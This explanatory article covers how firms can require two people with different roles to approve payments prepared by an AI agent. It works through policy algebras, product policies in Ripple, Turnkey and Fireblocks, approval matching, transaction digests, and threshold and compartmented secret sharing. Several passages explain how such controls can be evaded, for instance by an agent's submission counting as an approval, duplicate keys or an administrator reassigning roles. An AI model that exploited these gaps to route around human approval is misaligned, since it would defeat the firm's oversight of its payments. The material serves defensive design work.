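
Under the narrowest, exactly two people do the task and both are accountants. The term is Accountant ⊗ Accountant.

A looser policy requires two accountants and allows anyone else to take part. Its term is (Accountant ⊗ Accountant) ⊙ All⁺. Any group of one or more people satisfies All⁺, and because ⊙ allows overlap, the two accountants can satisfy it themselves. A third person is therefore optional, but would be required if the designer wrote ⊗ in place of ⊙.

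The remaining policy requires two or more people, all of them accountants. Its term is Accountant ⊗ Accountant⁺, meaning one accountant plus a separate group of one or more accountants.

| Who does the task | Exactly two accountants | Two accountants and anyone else | Accountants only, at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountant | No | No | No |
| Two accountants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three accountants | No | Yes | Yes |
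| Two accountants and a lawyer | No | Yes | No |

A policy is monotonic if a group that satisfies it still satisfies it after anyone joins. In the table, only "two accountants and anyone else" has this property. A firm might want a non-monotonic policy if the task exposes confidential salary records. Everyone who takes part should then have the right qualification, so the work should stop if a lawyer joins, even though the two accountants are still there. John McLean's 1988 framework for policies involving several people required monotonicity, so it could not express such a rule. Li and Wang dropped this requirement so that they could express all three policies.

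A designer who wants monotonicity has to write it into the term. Treasurer ⊗ Controller accepts Ana and Dee but rejects Ana, Dee and Eli, so adding Eli's approval would block the payment. The firm presumably wants (Treasurer ⊗ Controller) ⊙ All⁺ instead. If Chen is again only a treasurer, 21 groups of the firm's people, of any size, satisfy that term, while "at least two of five" accepts 26. The five extra groups are the four pairs whose members share a role and the group of all three treasurers.

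The wording of a rule also depends on whom the firm counts. Li and Wang apply a policy to everyone who carries out the task, not only the approvers. In their example, a company shares classified documents with business partners, and its security officer requires at least two managers to take part. Coordinators receive the request and send the document, while document administrators retrieve and prepare it. The designer adds approvals by two different managers before anyone retrieves the document. The coordinator's involvement would violate the policy Manager ⊗ Manager, so the officer writes (Manager ⊗ Manager) ⊙ All⁺.

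Counting an AI agent as a participant creates a further problem, because a set records who took part but not what each participant did. The term All ⊗ Treasurer ⊗ Controller requires three different participants, but it doesn't guarantee that the maker is separate from the approvers. Suppose Ana instructs the agent and then approves the payment along with Dee. The participants are the agent, Ana and Dee. The agent fills the place marked All, so the term accepts the payment even though Ana approved her own request. To prevent this, the software must record who did each step, as Nash and Poland's label on an invoice does.

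The algebra also cannot express a rule that equal numbers of treasurers and controllers must approve in a group of any size, but few payment policies need such a rule. Checking some of the longer terms by computer is slow, at least in theory, although a rule for two roles and five people is trivial to check.

### The firm's rule as a Boolean condition

Most software uses Boolean conditions, which are formulas that are either true or false. If each name stands for "this person has approved", the role rule is (Ana or Ben or Chen) and (Dee or Eli). It contains no "not", so an extra approval can never make it false. But the Boolean "and" behaves like ⊙, so if Chen is also a controller, his name appears in both brackets and his approval alone makes the formula true.

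The full rule therefore has to say that the two approvers are different people. It also needs the amount, the new payee, a deadline and the bar on the maker:

```
high_risk = (amount >= $100,000) or (payee is new)

release a high_risk payment only if
    now < expiry
    and some t and some c exist such that
        t is a treasurer and c is a controller
        and t is not the same person as c
        and t and c both approved this transaction digest
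        and neither t nor c is among the makers
```

The $100,000 limit is only an example. The makers are the agent and whoever instructed it. If Ana gave the instruction, the condition means that Ana and Dee cannot approve together but Ben and Dee can, and the permitted pairs fall from six to four. If Dee gave it, only Eli can approve as controller, which leaves three pairs.

The definition of high risk uses "or" because with "and" the agent could send $90,000 to a stranger without triggering the rule, since the amount is below the limit. "New" should also cover an existing supplier whose bank details have changed, because a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox will ask for that change. Payments that are not high-risk need their own rule, which could be as simple as requiring one approval.

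### The rule in Ripple Custody

Ripple sells custody software, which companies use to hold and send digital assets, so suppose the firm pays this supplier in digital currency. In Ripple's *Policy reference*, a policy has a condition, which determines the requests it covers, and a workflow, which lists the approvals those requests need. An abridged version of the firm's policy would look like this:

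```
intentTypes:   v0_CreateTransactionOrder
intentOrigin:  SystemSigned
condition:     context.submitter.custodyRoles.includes('payment-agent')
               && (BigInt(p.amount) >= LIMIT
                   || p.destination.type == 'Address')
workflow:      And
                 left:   RoleQuorum, role treasurer,  quorum 1
                 right:  RoleQuorum, role controller, quorum 1
```

Here `p` stands for the path to the payment's details, and `LIMIT` is $100,000 in the smallest unit of the currency. A condition can't call outside systems to look up an exchange rate, so someone has to update `LIMIT` by hand for a currency whose price moves. The destination type `Address` means the firm has not registered the recipient. Ripple's *Policy examples* uses the same test for transfers to unknown addresses and requires two approvals from transaction operators and two from compliance staff.

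Ripple counts each user only once in the whole workflow, so its `And` works like ⊗ but doesn't count extra people. If Chen holds both roles, he can't approve alone, but he and Ana can still approve together. The software detects duplicates by comparing public keys, so a second account with a different key would presumably let Chen count twice.

The line `SystemSigned` matters for an AI agent because Ripple treats payments submitted by users and services differently. It counts an ordinary user's submission as the first approval, but it does not count a service's submission, so people must supply every approval. If the firm instead enrolled the agent as a user with the treasurer role and left the policy open to users' requests, the agent's own proposal would count as the treasurer's approval, and Dee's would be the only human approval of the $250,000.

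Ripple's restriction on the maker is also narrower than the firm's. Ripple's *Users and roles* states that the user who creates a request cannot be its sole approver. The agent created this request, so the restriction doesn't cover Ana, and the workflow has no way to specify "any treasurer except Ana".

In Ripple's standard procedure for users' requests, the submitter sets the deadline in the request. The policy does not include a deadline, so an agent enrolled as a user would set its own unless other software checked it. Ripple treats an expired request as rejected.

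Small mistakes in a policy can remove the rule. If the firm leaves out the workflow, Ripple approves matching payments automatically, but if the workflow is empty, Ripple rejects them. If several policies match a payment, only the highest-ranked one applies, so a lenient policy for routine payments could override this one if someone ranked it higher. If no policy matches, the payment can't go ahead.

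### The rule in Turnkey

Turnkey, which provides wallets and signing services to software developers, puts everything into Boolean expressions. Users carry tags, which can serve as roles. In the grammar that Turnkey's *Policy language* sets out, the firm's rule for payments on the Ethereum network could read:

```
condition:  activity.action == 'SIGN'
            && (eth.tx.value >= LIMIT
                || ['KNOWN_1', 'KNOWN_2'].all(a, eth.tx.to != a))

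consensus:  approvers.any(u, u.tags.contains('TREASURER'))
            && approvers.any(u, u.tags.contains('CONTROLLER'))
            && approvers.filter(u, u.tags.contains('TREASURER')
                   || u.tags.contains('CONTROLLER')).count() >= 2
```

The condition covers any payment that is large or whose recipient is not one of the known addresses. The listed operators don't include a plain "not", so the expression compares the recipient with each known address.

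The first two lines of the consensus field require a treasurer and a controller. Turnkey counts a user with both tags towards both minimums, so these lines by themselves would let Chen, who holds both, approve alone. The remaining lines require at least two approvers who each hold at least one of the tags, which guarantees that different people can fill the two roles. For example, if Ana holds the treasurer tag, Ana can fill the treasurer's role and Chen the controller's. Requiring any two approvers would not be enough, because Chen could then approve with a colleague from marketing who holds neither tag.

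The consensus field has keywords for the users who approved and the credentials they used, but none for the user who started the request. The firm can withhold both tags from the agent and exclude a particular person by her identifier, but it can't write a rule that excludes whoever asked for the payment. Turnkey also has an optional time field that determines when a policy is active. The firm could use it to confine large payments to office hours, but not to set a deadline for a particular payment.

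In Turnkey, an explicit refusal always overrides a permission, but this policy only grants permission, so it can't block what another policy allows. If an older policy lets Ana sign any transaction, she could still send the $250,000 under that one. Requests approved by the root quorum, the top-level group of approvers, bypass policies.

### Products that count and products that name roles

JetBrains, whose TeamCity software builds and tests other programs, has a syntax so short that the two kinds of rule fit side by side. It governs software builds and not payments, but the logic is the same. Following the pattern that JetBrains documents, this rule needs one approval from each group:

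```
group:TREASURERS:1
group:CONTROLLERS:1
```

This one needs two approvals from the groups combined:

```
(groups:TREASURERS,CONTROLLERS):2
```

With one job per person, the separate lines permit six pairs and the combined line permits all ten.

Several financial products document only how many approvals are required, without naming the roles that must give them. *Create Policy*, a developer guide from the payments company Bitnob, describes rules that can test the amount and destination address in detail but specify only a number of approvals, such as two. Kraken's *Policies, approvals, and governance*, which covers business accounts at the cryptocurrency exchange, similarly describes a required number of approvals for each type of action, though members can't approve their own requests.

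A product can let a firm choose which roles may approve a transaction and still only count approvals, without requiring one from each role. Dynamic's *Quorum policies* describes a feature, announced but not yet released by the wallet company, that lets a firm set how many approvals it needs and which roles may give them. If the firm asked for two approvals and listed treasurers and controllers, Ana and Ben would satisfy the rule.

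Fireblocks, another custody company, offers both kinds. Its *Define Approval Quorums* describes an Admin Quorum, which requires a set number of administrators to approve changes such as adding a new destination address. For transactions, Fireblocks lets a firm set a minimum number of approvals for each of several groups and join the groups with "and" or "or". A separate switch determines whether the person who started the transaction may also approve it. Fireblocks warns customers not to put a user in two approving groups, because that user's approval would count twice.

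Rules in two products that guard passwords and keys can also name groups. The firm could use either product to protect the credential its payment software uses to log in to the bank. HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization* explains how to require one approval from each of two groups, and adds that one approval from a member of both satisfies both requirements. *Control groups*, the documentation for the open-source alternative OpenBao, describes the same rule for overlapping members, but by default OpenBao doesn't let requesters approve their own requests. With both products, the approvers release a credential and not a specific payment, so the firm would still need other software to check the amount and the payee.

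| Product | What the rule can require | If Chen belongs to both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bitnob | A number of approvals | Groups play no part |
| Kraken | A number of approvals | Groups play no part |
| Dynamic (unreleased) | A number of approvals from a list of roles | His roles only make him eligible |
| Fireblocks, approval groups | A minimum from each group | His approval counts twice |
| Turnkey | A minimum from each tag | He counts towards both minimums |
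| HashiCorp | A minimum from each group | One approval meets both |
| OpenBao | A minimum from each group | One approval meets both |
| Ripple | A minimum from each role | He counts once |

Deadlines vary as well. The wallet company Privy cancels a pending request after 72 hours by default, while HashiCorp's example of a more elaborate policy counts only approvals from the last hour. Under a 72-hour deadline, Dee could approve an order on Monday and Ana on Wednesday, even if the supplier phoned on Tuesday to say its mailbox had been hacked. The order would not have changed, so its digest would still match Dee's approval. With a one-hour limit on approvals, Dee would have to review the order again.

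A firm whose product only counts approvals may have involved both roles until now by letting treasurers start payments and controllers approve them, so that one approval was enough. Once an AI agent starts the payments, a controller still has to approve them, but no treasurer has to see them.

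## How can a system check that the rule is obeyed?

Software can check a role rule when the firm assigns roles and permissions, by testing whether the assignment would let too few people complete a payment. It can also check the rule when approvals for a payment arrive, by testing whether they satisfy it. A firm can pass either check and fail the other. If Chen is both a treasurer and a controller, the approvals from Ana and Dee for the $250,000 payment may be valid, but Chen may also be able to make a payment alone. Even if nobody holds both roles, poorly written software can release a payment for which Dee approved a different amount.

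Both checks belong in ordinary software outside the AI model. Jing found that such software was far better at stopping dangerous actions than an instruction telling the model to seek approval, although the two were tested on different samples of cases.

### Checking the approvals in hand

Suppose the agent has prepared the order, and approvals have arrived from Ana and Dee. Before it releases the money, the software should:

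1. Verify each signature with the approver's public key, and look up whose key it is. Ana's everyday key and her spare both count as Ana.
2. Look up the roles that each of these people holds at that moment.
3. Discard any approval from a maker.
4. Discard any approval whose transaction digest differs from the digest of the order that is about to go to the bank.
5. Match the remaining approvers to the places in the rule, one person to each place.
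6. Mark the approvals as used, release the payment, and record who filled which place.

If the software can't fill every place, the payment waits.

An approver's role can change while a payment awaits release. Suppose a payment needs approval from a controller and a treasurer. Dee approves it on Monday as a controller, moves to the treasury on Tuesday, and approves it again on Wednesday as a treasurer. Software that stores only the approvers' roles would count both approvals, even though they came from one person. If it instead stores names and looks up roles just before release, it counts Dee once, as a treasurer, and holds the payment until a controller approves.

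The lookup is reliable only if the role list is accurate, and many systems use a saved copy that may be hours old. *Provable Compliance* would set a maximum age for each kind of information and treat an item as fresh enough if the time since it was last observed is no more than that maximum. A low-risk payment might rely on a recent copy, while a high-risk one might require a live query. The firm would want a live query before sending $250,000 to a stranger.

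### Matching people to places

Matching becomes difficult once somebody holds two roles. Suppose Chen is again both a treasurer and a controller, and the rule requires one of each, from different people. Chen approves first, and the software counts him as the treasurer. Ana, who is only a treasurer, approves next. She can't count as the controller, so the software refuses the payment. But Ana and Chen satisfy the rule, with Ana as the treasurer and Chen as the controller. If Ana had approved first, the same software would have accepted both.

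The firm may not want this pair, since both are treasurers. If so, it should exclude them in the rule so that the outcome doesn't depend on who reached the approval screen first.

Software that counts roles instead of placing people makes the opposite error, described in the previous section, and lets Chen release the payment alone.

A correct check tries to reassign earlier approvers to other roles before it rejects a new one. If Ana approves when Chen already fills the treasurer's role, the software looks for another role Chen could fill, then counts him as the controller and Ana as the treasurer. Mathematicians call this problem bipartite matching, and fast methods exist for solving it even with many people and roles.

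A theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935 gives an equivalent test by counting. Different people can fill all the places if, for every group of roles, the approvers who hold at least one of those roles are at least as numerous as the places for those roles. If a rule requires *a* treasurers and *b* controllers, the approvers must include:

- at least *a* treasurers,
- at least *b* controllers, and
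- at least *a* + *b* people who hold either role.

The Turnkey policy in the previous section applies this test with *a* = *b* = 1, which is why it needed the extra line requiring two approvers. For Ana and Chen, the three counts are 2, 1 and 2, so they pass. For Chen alone, the counts are 1, 1 and 1, so he fails because the last count should be 2. A rule with *r* roles needs 2ʳ − 1 counts, so rearranging people is quicker when there are many roles.

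### One digest, used once

The digest ties an approval to a single payment. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) compute it from the payer, the payee, the destination account, the amount, the currency and the fees, among other details. They also include a nonce, a number the system never repeats, so that two otherwise identical payments have different digests. The digest also covers a validity window, so the approvers sign the deadline too. The software must first write all this in one fixed format, because "$250,000" and "250000.00 USD" are the same amount but would produce different digests.

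This also prevents some failures that have nothing to do with AI. Blackburn and colleagues mention a payment that two people approve on a screen that doesn't match the file later sent to the bank, and a supplier's account that changes after someone has approved the invoice. Comparing the outgoing order with a digest of what the approvers saw catches both. It doesn't help if a false display shows Dee one payment while she signs another.

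An approval must also stop working once the firm has used it. Otherwise a software fault, or the agent, could send the same order again, and its digest would still match. Before it sends the order, the software should check that the approvals are unused and mark them as used in one indivisible operation, so that two copies of the program running at once can't both use them. If the connection then fails, the firm may not know whether the payment went through. It should ask the bank before it collects new approvals, or it may pay twice.

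Spending limits need similar treatment. Suppose the firm allows $400,000 a month in payments to new suppliers, and two orders for $250,000 arrive at the same instant. If the software checks both against the full $400,000 before it deducts either, both pass and the firm spends $500,000. Under the ChainIT design that both papers describe, the software sets aside the money for one order before it authorises payment. Only $150,000 then remains, so the other order fails.

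### A proposed protocol

*Provable Compliance* combines these checks in a protocol for group approvals, such as when two people must approve the file of bank transfers in its example. The system may assess each person separately, using the current policy, evidence of the person's identity and evidence relevant to their role. It records the group rule with the file's digest. Once every condition holds, it reserves the amount and issues a short-lived credential that authorises only this transaction. The payment software uses up the credential when it sends the order.

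At that moment ten conditions must all be true, including that the approvals are complete, the authority behind them is still valid, the digest matches, the reservation exists and nobody has used the credential before. If any condition is false, the payment doesn't go ahead, and the software may not fall back on an older decision or a more general login.

The companion paper treats a payment as outside an agent's standing grant if it involves a new payee, a changed destination, a higher value or an irreversible method of payment. A person with independent authority must then approve the exact digest, with a biometric check. The firm's payment to its new supplier would therefore need approval from at least one person, even if the agent had a high spending limit.

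The example with two approvers does not require them to have different roles. The firm would have to add "one treasurer and one controller" to the protocol's authority record, which can include separation-of-duties requirements.

The protocol is also a design without field results. Executives of ChainIT, which sells the underlying products, wrote the paper. The company lists its identity records, authority records and rules engine as in production, but the software that turns the rules' results into a decision is still in development. Enforcement at the payment providers depends on other companies. The paper includes no measured error rates or delays, and the remaining work includes tests with changed digests and simultaneous requests. According to the paper, people who satisfy the formal rules may still collude or act under coercion.

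### Could too few people complete the task?

A firm can't tell from one payment's approvals whether it has given somebody too much power. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines a static separation-of-duty policy using the *n* permissions that a task requires and the smallest number of people, *k*, who should be able to complete it. The policy requires that no *k* − 1 people together hold all *n* permissions. When *k* = 2, no single person may hold them all.

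Their example is Clark and Wilson's purchase, with one permission for each of its four steps. The company wants the whole purchase to need at least three people. It also wants ordering and payment to need at least two, so that nobody can pay for his own order. It has assigned the permissions and roles like this:

| Role | What the role may do | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Order goods | Carl |
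| Quality | Order goods | Bob |
| Warehouse | Record that goods arrived | Alice |
| Accounting | Record the invoice | Bob |
| Finance | Authorise payment | Alice |

Alice can record goods and authorise payment, while Bob can order goods and record invoices. Nobody can both order and pay, so the company meets its second policy. But Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions, and the first policy requires three people to take part. If the company moves the Finance role from Alice to a new employee, Dora, all three must take part and both policies hold.

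For *k* = 2, software only has to check each person's permissions individually. For *k* = 3, it has to check every pair of people, and the firm's five people form ten pairs. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users, who form about 800 million pairs. If the bank required four people for a task, an exhaustive search would cover about 10.7 trillion groups of three.

Checking whether an assignment of permissions is safe is coNP-complete in general. To show that an assignment is unsafe, it is enough to name a group that is too small and holds every permission, which a computer can confirm quickly by adding up what its members may do. To show that an assignment is safe, the computer has to rule out every such group, and no known method always avoids a search that grows exponentially. The proof uses a hard problem called set covering, which asks whether a fixed number of sets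 from a collection can together include every item on a list. In this case, each person is treated as a set of permissions.

This is manageable for most firms because the time needed grows exponentially only with *k*, and few payment policies require more than two or three people.

### Mutually exclusive roles

Many systems avoid the search by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive, meaning no one may hold them together. A more general constraint forbids anyone from holding *t* or more roles on a list of *m*. Software can check this easily by counting how many of the listed roles each person holds. When the company appoints someone, the software only has to count that person's roles.

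In the purchasing example, the company could forbid anyone from holding more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles. Recording the goods, recording the invoice and authorising payment would then always take three people. If the company also barred anyone in Finance from holding the Engineering or Quality role, nobody could both order goods and authorise payment for them. The software would have refused to give Alice both the Warehouse and Finance roles.

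These constraints work only if each role has the right permissions. Suppose an administrator lets the Warehouse role authorise payments. A warehouse clerk who also belongs to Engineering can now order goods, record their arrival and pay for them without breaking any constraint. If a single role has all four permissions, making roles mutually exclusive cannot stop one person from completing the whole transaction alone.

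Someone therefore has to verify that the constraints still enforce the policy, and Li and colleagues prove that this is also coNP-complete. The problem stays coNP-complete even when the constraints only forbid pairs of roles and the policy only says that no single person may hold every permission. It is hard because a person can get the same permission through more than one role. For example, an employee can order goods through Engineering or Quality, and each such alternative multiplies the combinations of roles that the check must rule out.

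In practice, a company can translate the question into one long logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and handles most large formulas well. The company has to repeat this only when it changes what a role may do or which roles inherit from others. When it appoints someone to a role, it needs only the easy count. The formula's size depends mostly on the number of roles, and the European bank had only about 1,300.

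Exclusive roles may also forbid arrangements that the policy allows. Leaving the Quality role aside, suppose the company only requires three people for a purchase. Alice holds Warehouse and Accounting, Bob holds Engineering and Carl holds Finance. No two of them can complete a purchase, so the policy holds, but the constraint on Warehouse, Accounting and Finance forbids Alice from holding both her roles. The company could instead apply the constraint to Engineering, Warehouse and Finance. Alice could then keep both roles, but nobody could combine Engineering with Warehouse, even where that would be harmless.

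No choice of constraints solves this, because each constraint applies to one person at a time, but whether Alice can safely hold two roles depends on what her colleagues hold. Li and colleagues prove that exclusive roles cannot exactly enforce a policy that requires more than two people but fewer people than there are roles. Exclusive roles can do so exactly when the policy requires only two people, by forbidding anyone to hold all the roles, and when it requires a different person for each role, by forbidding anyone to hold more than one.

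Because the firm has two approving roles and wants two people, forbidding anyone to be both a treasurer and a controller matches that requirement exactly. The constraint must also count inherited roles. If the firm's software gives a chief financial officer every right of both roles, nobody can hold that position without breaking the constraint, so the firm would have to define the job more narrowly.

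### The history of each payment

A static check can miss a person who holds conflicting permissions at different times. Li and colleagues describe an employee who places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He never holds both permissions at once, so the static check always passes, yet he can authorise payment for his own order. They suggest cancelling unfinished transactions when someone loses a permission, or keeping a history of transactions.

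Nash and Poland's label keeps that kind of history, so Chen could act as treasurer on one payment and as controller on the next. A small firm may need this during holidays.

The history protects only the payments recorded in it. If the firm can also pay through its bank's website, and the site gives Chen one login as a treasurer and another as a controller, he may be able to approve the same payment twice there. Forbidding him to hold both roles prevents this too, provided the firm keeps the bank's list of users up to date. The firm has reason to use both methods for high-risk payments, since the static rule limits what Chen could ever do and the history covers a change of job halfway through a payment.

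The term "dynamic separation of duty" can mislead buyers. In the American standard for role-based access control, the feature with this name only stops a user from activating two mutually exclusive roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues point out that the user can log out, log in again under the other role and finish the task alone. They regard the feature as a way to limit how much power a person uses at one time, which is useful but doesn't separate duties.

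### Payments that nobody may finish

If both controllers resign, the firm can't pay its new supplier, but it still passes the static check because no single person can release a high-risk payment. The static policy sets only the minimum number of people needed to complete a task, so the firm must also check that its staff can complete the task.

Such a block may appear only partway through the process. Suppose a firm requires four different people for each payment to a new supplier. A member of the finance staff instructs the agent, a treasurer and a controller approve the payment, and another controller reconciles the bank account afterwards. Dee and Eli are the only controllers. If Ana instructs the agent, Ben can approve as treasurer, Dee can approve as controller and Eli can reconcile the account. If Dee instructs the agent, Eli has to approve as controller, and the firm discovers only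 after the money has gone that no controller is left to reconcile the account.

To prevent this, the software can check before each step whether suitable people would remain for all the later steps. It would have rejected Dee's instruction and prompted her to ask a treasurer to give it instead. With only five people and four steps, the software can try every combination.

Hiring more people doesn't always help. A workflow may also include binding of duty, a rule that whoever did one step must do another. Suppose the firm requires the controller who checks the contract to approve the payment, and the controller who approves the payment to answer the bank's questions. If it also forbids anyone who checked the contract from speaking to the bank, no payment can be completed, however many controllers the firm has. Each rule sounds sensible alone, and different managers may have written them.

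When a payment gets stuck, somebody will want to loosen the rule. If Eli is on holiday and Dee gave the instruction, the quickest solution is to make Ben a controller for the afternoon. Ben and Ana could then release the payment without any real controller having seen it, and the software's check would still pass.

### Who can change the roles, the rules or the software?

The person who can make Ben a controller has power over every payment without being an approver. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to find such people. An analyst picks one consequential action, such as this $250,000 payment, and lists every complete way to bring it about. The list includes updates, password recovery, emergency overrides and maintenance access as well as the normal procedure.

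The analyst then groups everything under common control into what the paper calls a trust domain. Two approvals from one domain count as one, even if they come from differently named accounts. For each way of making the payment, the analyst lists the domains that have to take part, then crosses out any set that contains a smaller set that could make the payment. The remaining sets are the smallest groups of domains that can make the payment.

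Suppose Chen is only a treasurer again. Once the agent has prepared the order, any of the six pairs of one treasurer and one controller can release it. Suppose also that an administrator, Fay, maintains the list of roles and can reset passwords. If she can assign the treasurer and controller roles to two accounts she controls, or take over Ana's and Dee's accounts, she can give both approvals herself, and the firm's two-person rule doesn't constrain her. The list of who can release the order then has seven entries, the six pairs and Fay alone.

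Whether two approvers are independent also depends on the threat. Ana and Dee are independent if the firm is worried about bribery, because a criminal would have to bribe them both. But they belong to one domain if the threat is a thief who steals Fay's password, since that password gives the thief access to both of their accounts.

Wu and colleagues also set out four tests for whether a final check is really independent of some other party. Applied to Fay, they come out like this:

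| Test | What Fay might be able to do | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Can she change the rule? | Raise the limit for high-risk payments from $100,000 to $1 million | A treasurer and a controller must approve every change to roles or rules |
| Can she supply everything the rule requires? | Reset both approvers' passwords | Approvers sign with keys that she can't copy or replace |
| Can she disable the check? | Install payment software that lacks it | Someone outside her team must approve each new version |
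| Can she avoid the check? | Log in to the bank directly | The bank accepts only orders that carry both signatures |

The safeguards must also cover the list of people who approve changes to the rules. If Fay can edit that list, she can add herself and then change whatever rules she likes. The firm should require the same two approvals for a change to the list. It may also delay each change by a day and notify all five approvers, so that an honest one has time to object. Emergency appointments would then take a day too, so the firm has reason to name stand-ins in advance.

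The method finds only the powers that the analyst thought to list, and it can't show that separate people won't collude. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its authors work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu. They applied the method to a model of their own company's protocol and found that the normal procedure needed five separate domains, but a route that involved replacing certificates needed only three. They did not determine whether anyone could get round the final check in a deployed system.

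Control over the records is separate from control over payments, since a party that can make a payment may not be able to hide it. If Fay can also delete entries from the approval log and decide which version is official, the firm's own records may never show what she did. The bank keeps a record that she can't edit, so the firm should have the bank send its statements straight to Eli.

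## Can the signing keys themselves enforce the roles?

Signing keys can enforce the roles to some extent. A firm can set them up so that a valid payment requires both a treasurer's key and a controller's key, whatever the payment software does. But the cryptography checks only keys, so it can't detect that Chen has a key of each kind, that Dee has changed jobs or that Ana left her key on the agent's machine.

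An approver who signs digitally has two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may know. Her device combines the private key with the transaction digest to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature against the digest and the public key, but producing it without the private key is infeasible. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody used the approver's key on this exact payment.

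### Three designs

In the simplest design, Ana and Dee each sign the order, and a policy engine checks both signatures against the list of roles. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent's work, handles joint approval similarly. One person issues a signed token, another issues a second token that refers to the first, and the recipient verifies each separately, so an auditor can see both approvals. But the protocol only records permission, and other software must compare it with what the agent does. It also describes the permitted task in free text, so the firm would have to add the transaction digest.

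The weakness of this design is that the bank may never see the signatures. If the payment software logs in to the bank with its own credential, a thief who steals that credential can send payments without Ana's key or Dee's.

A multisignature wallet removes this weakness for payments in digital currency. Each payment needs signatures from several different keys, and the computers that run the currency's network reject any payment with too few. A thief therefore needs several keys to empty the wallet.

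With a threshold signature, each approver has a share of a single private key. A minimum number of approvers must work together to produce one signature, which looks as if one person had made it.

| | Separate signatures and a policy engine | Multisignature wallet | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see which approvers signed? | Anyone with access to the firm's records | Usually anyone who reads the blockchain, which shows keys but not names | Whoever coordinated the signing |
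| What must a thief steal? | A key from each role, or the payment software's credential | Enough keys to satisfy the wallet's rule | Enough shares to reach the threshold |
| What happens when an approver leaves? | The firm takes her off the list | The others replace her key, which on Bitcoin means moving the money to a new address | The others replace their shares and destroy the old ones |

None of the three protects approvers who misunderstand what they are signing, which is how thieves have emptied some multisignature wallets.

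### One key in five shares

Threshold signatures build on secret sharing, a way to divide a number so that only a large enough group can recover it. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has a copy of the key, any of them can misuse it, but if all of them must cooperate, one absence stops every payment. He proposed giving each executive a card with a share of the key. A signing device would rebuild the key from any three cards, sign the cheque and destroy its copy, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices.

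The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the firm's private key is 42 and any two of its five approvers should be able to recover it. (A real key has dozens of digits.) Someone picks a random line that passes through 42 at *x* = 0, such as *f*(*x*) = 42 + 7*x*, and gives each approver the value at a different point:

| | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dee | Eli |
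|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Share, *f*(*x*) | 49 | 56 | 63 | 70 | 77 |

Ana and Ben can extend their line back to zero and get 2 × 49 − 56 = 42. Ana and Dee, whose points are further apart, get (4 × 49 − 70) ÷ 3 = 42. To require three approvers, the firm would use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so the numbers start again at 0 after 100, and 105 becomes 4. This hides the secret completely from any one approver. Ana knows that the line passes through 49 at *x* = 1, but exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 100. If the secret were 60, for example, the slope would be 90, since 60 + 90 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101. She has no reason to prefer any of these lines to the others.

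The calculation uses only the shares and their positions, so Ana and Ben, who are both treasurers, can recover the key as easily as Ana and Dee can. Shamir did suggest giving more shares to people who should have more power. With a threshold of three, the president would get three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. The president could sign alone, and a vice-president would need one colleague.

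But no choice of weights can express "one treasurer and one controller". Suppose approval needs a total weight of *k*. Ana and Dee together must reach *k*, and so must Ben and Eli, so the four of them have a total weight of at least 2*k*. But Ana and Ben together must fall short of *k*, and so must Dee and Eli, so the same four people have a total weight below 2*k*, which is a contradiction.

### A scheme that separates the roles

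The rule is easy to enforce with padlocks. The firm puts two padlocks on a box and gives every treasurer a key to one and every controller a key to the other, so opening it takes one of each. Requiring any two of five people is harder because it takes five padlocks, with each person missing the key to a different one.

Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, described the numerical equivalent, which he called a compartmented scheme. In his example, a treaty requires two members of a Russian team and two of an American team to agree before an action can go ahead, so extra Russians can't replace a missing American.

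The firm can build one by splitting the secret 42 into two parts, one for each role. It picks the treasury's part at random, say 17, and sets the control part to 25 so that the two add up to 42. Every treasurer gets 17 and every controller gets 25. Ana and Dee can add their numbers and recover 42. All three treasurers together know only 17, and the secret could still be any number from 0 to 100 because the control part could be any number in that range.

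If the firm wants to require two treasurers and one controller, it can split the treasury's part among the treasurers by Shamir's method. On the line *f*(*x*) = 17 + 5*x*, Ana gets 22, Ben gets 27 and Chen gets 32. Ana and Ben recover 2 × 22 − 27 = 17, and Dee adds 25 to reach 42. Any two treasurers can recover the 17. One treasurer can't, even with both controllers, because one point doesn't determine the line.

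*Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* (Tassa and Dyn) defines a compartmented rule by a minimum for each group and a minimum for everyone together, which may be larger than the sum of the groups' minimums. The firm might require at least one treasurer, at least one controller and at least three people in all. It could split the secret into three parts, give one to every treasurer and another to every controller, and share the third so that any three of the five people can recover it. Each person would then have two numbers to protect. *Some Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes* (Brickell, 1990) constructs schemes for compartmented rules that give each person only one number, drawn from the same range as the secret.

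Minimums can't express every sensible rule. Suppose the firm adds its lawyers as a third approving department and wants approvals from any two of the three. Since any department may be absent, every department's minimum is zero, and two treasurers would satisfy the minimums. Tassa and Dyn also study rules with maximums, which would let the firm require two approvals but count at most one from each department. Here, the firm could draw a line through 42, assign one point on it to each department and give everyone in a department the same share.

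The firm can also prepare for absences without giving anyone extra power in advance. Simmons describes shares that are useless until someone supplies a further piece of information. Suppose the firm wants Gus to stand in if both controllers fall ill. It gives him the random number 60, and the board keeps 66 in a safe. Neither number alone reveals anything about the control part, but adding them gives it, since 60 + 66 = 126, which is 25 modulo 101. Once the board gives Gus its number, he can act as a controller.

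These schemes depend on the firm giving the right numbers to the right people. If Chen receives both 17 and 25, he can recover the key alone, as he could under a policy that let one person fill both roles. Whoever splits the secret also knows all of it. If Fay, the administrator, chose 17 and 25, she could sign payments by herself unless she destroyed every copy. The approvers can avoid depending on her by generating the key jointly, using a protocol in which each contributes randomness and none learns the whole key.

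### Signing without rebuilding the key

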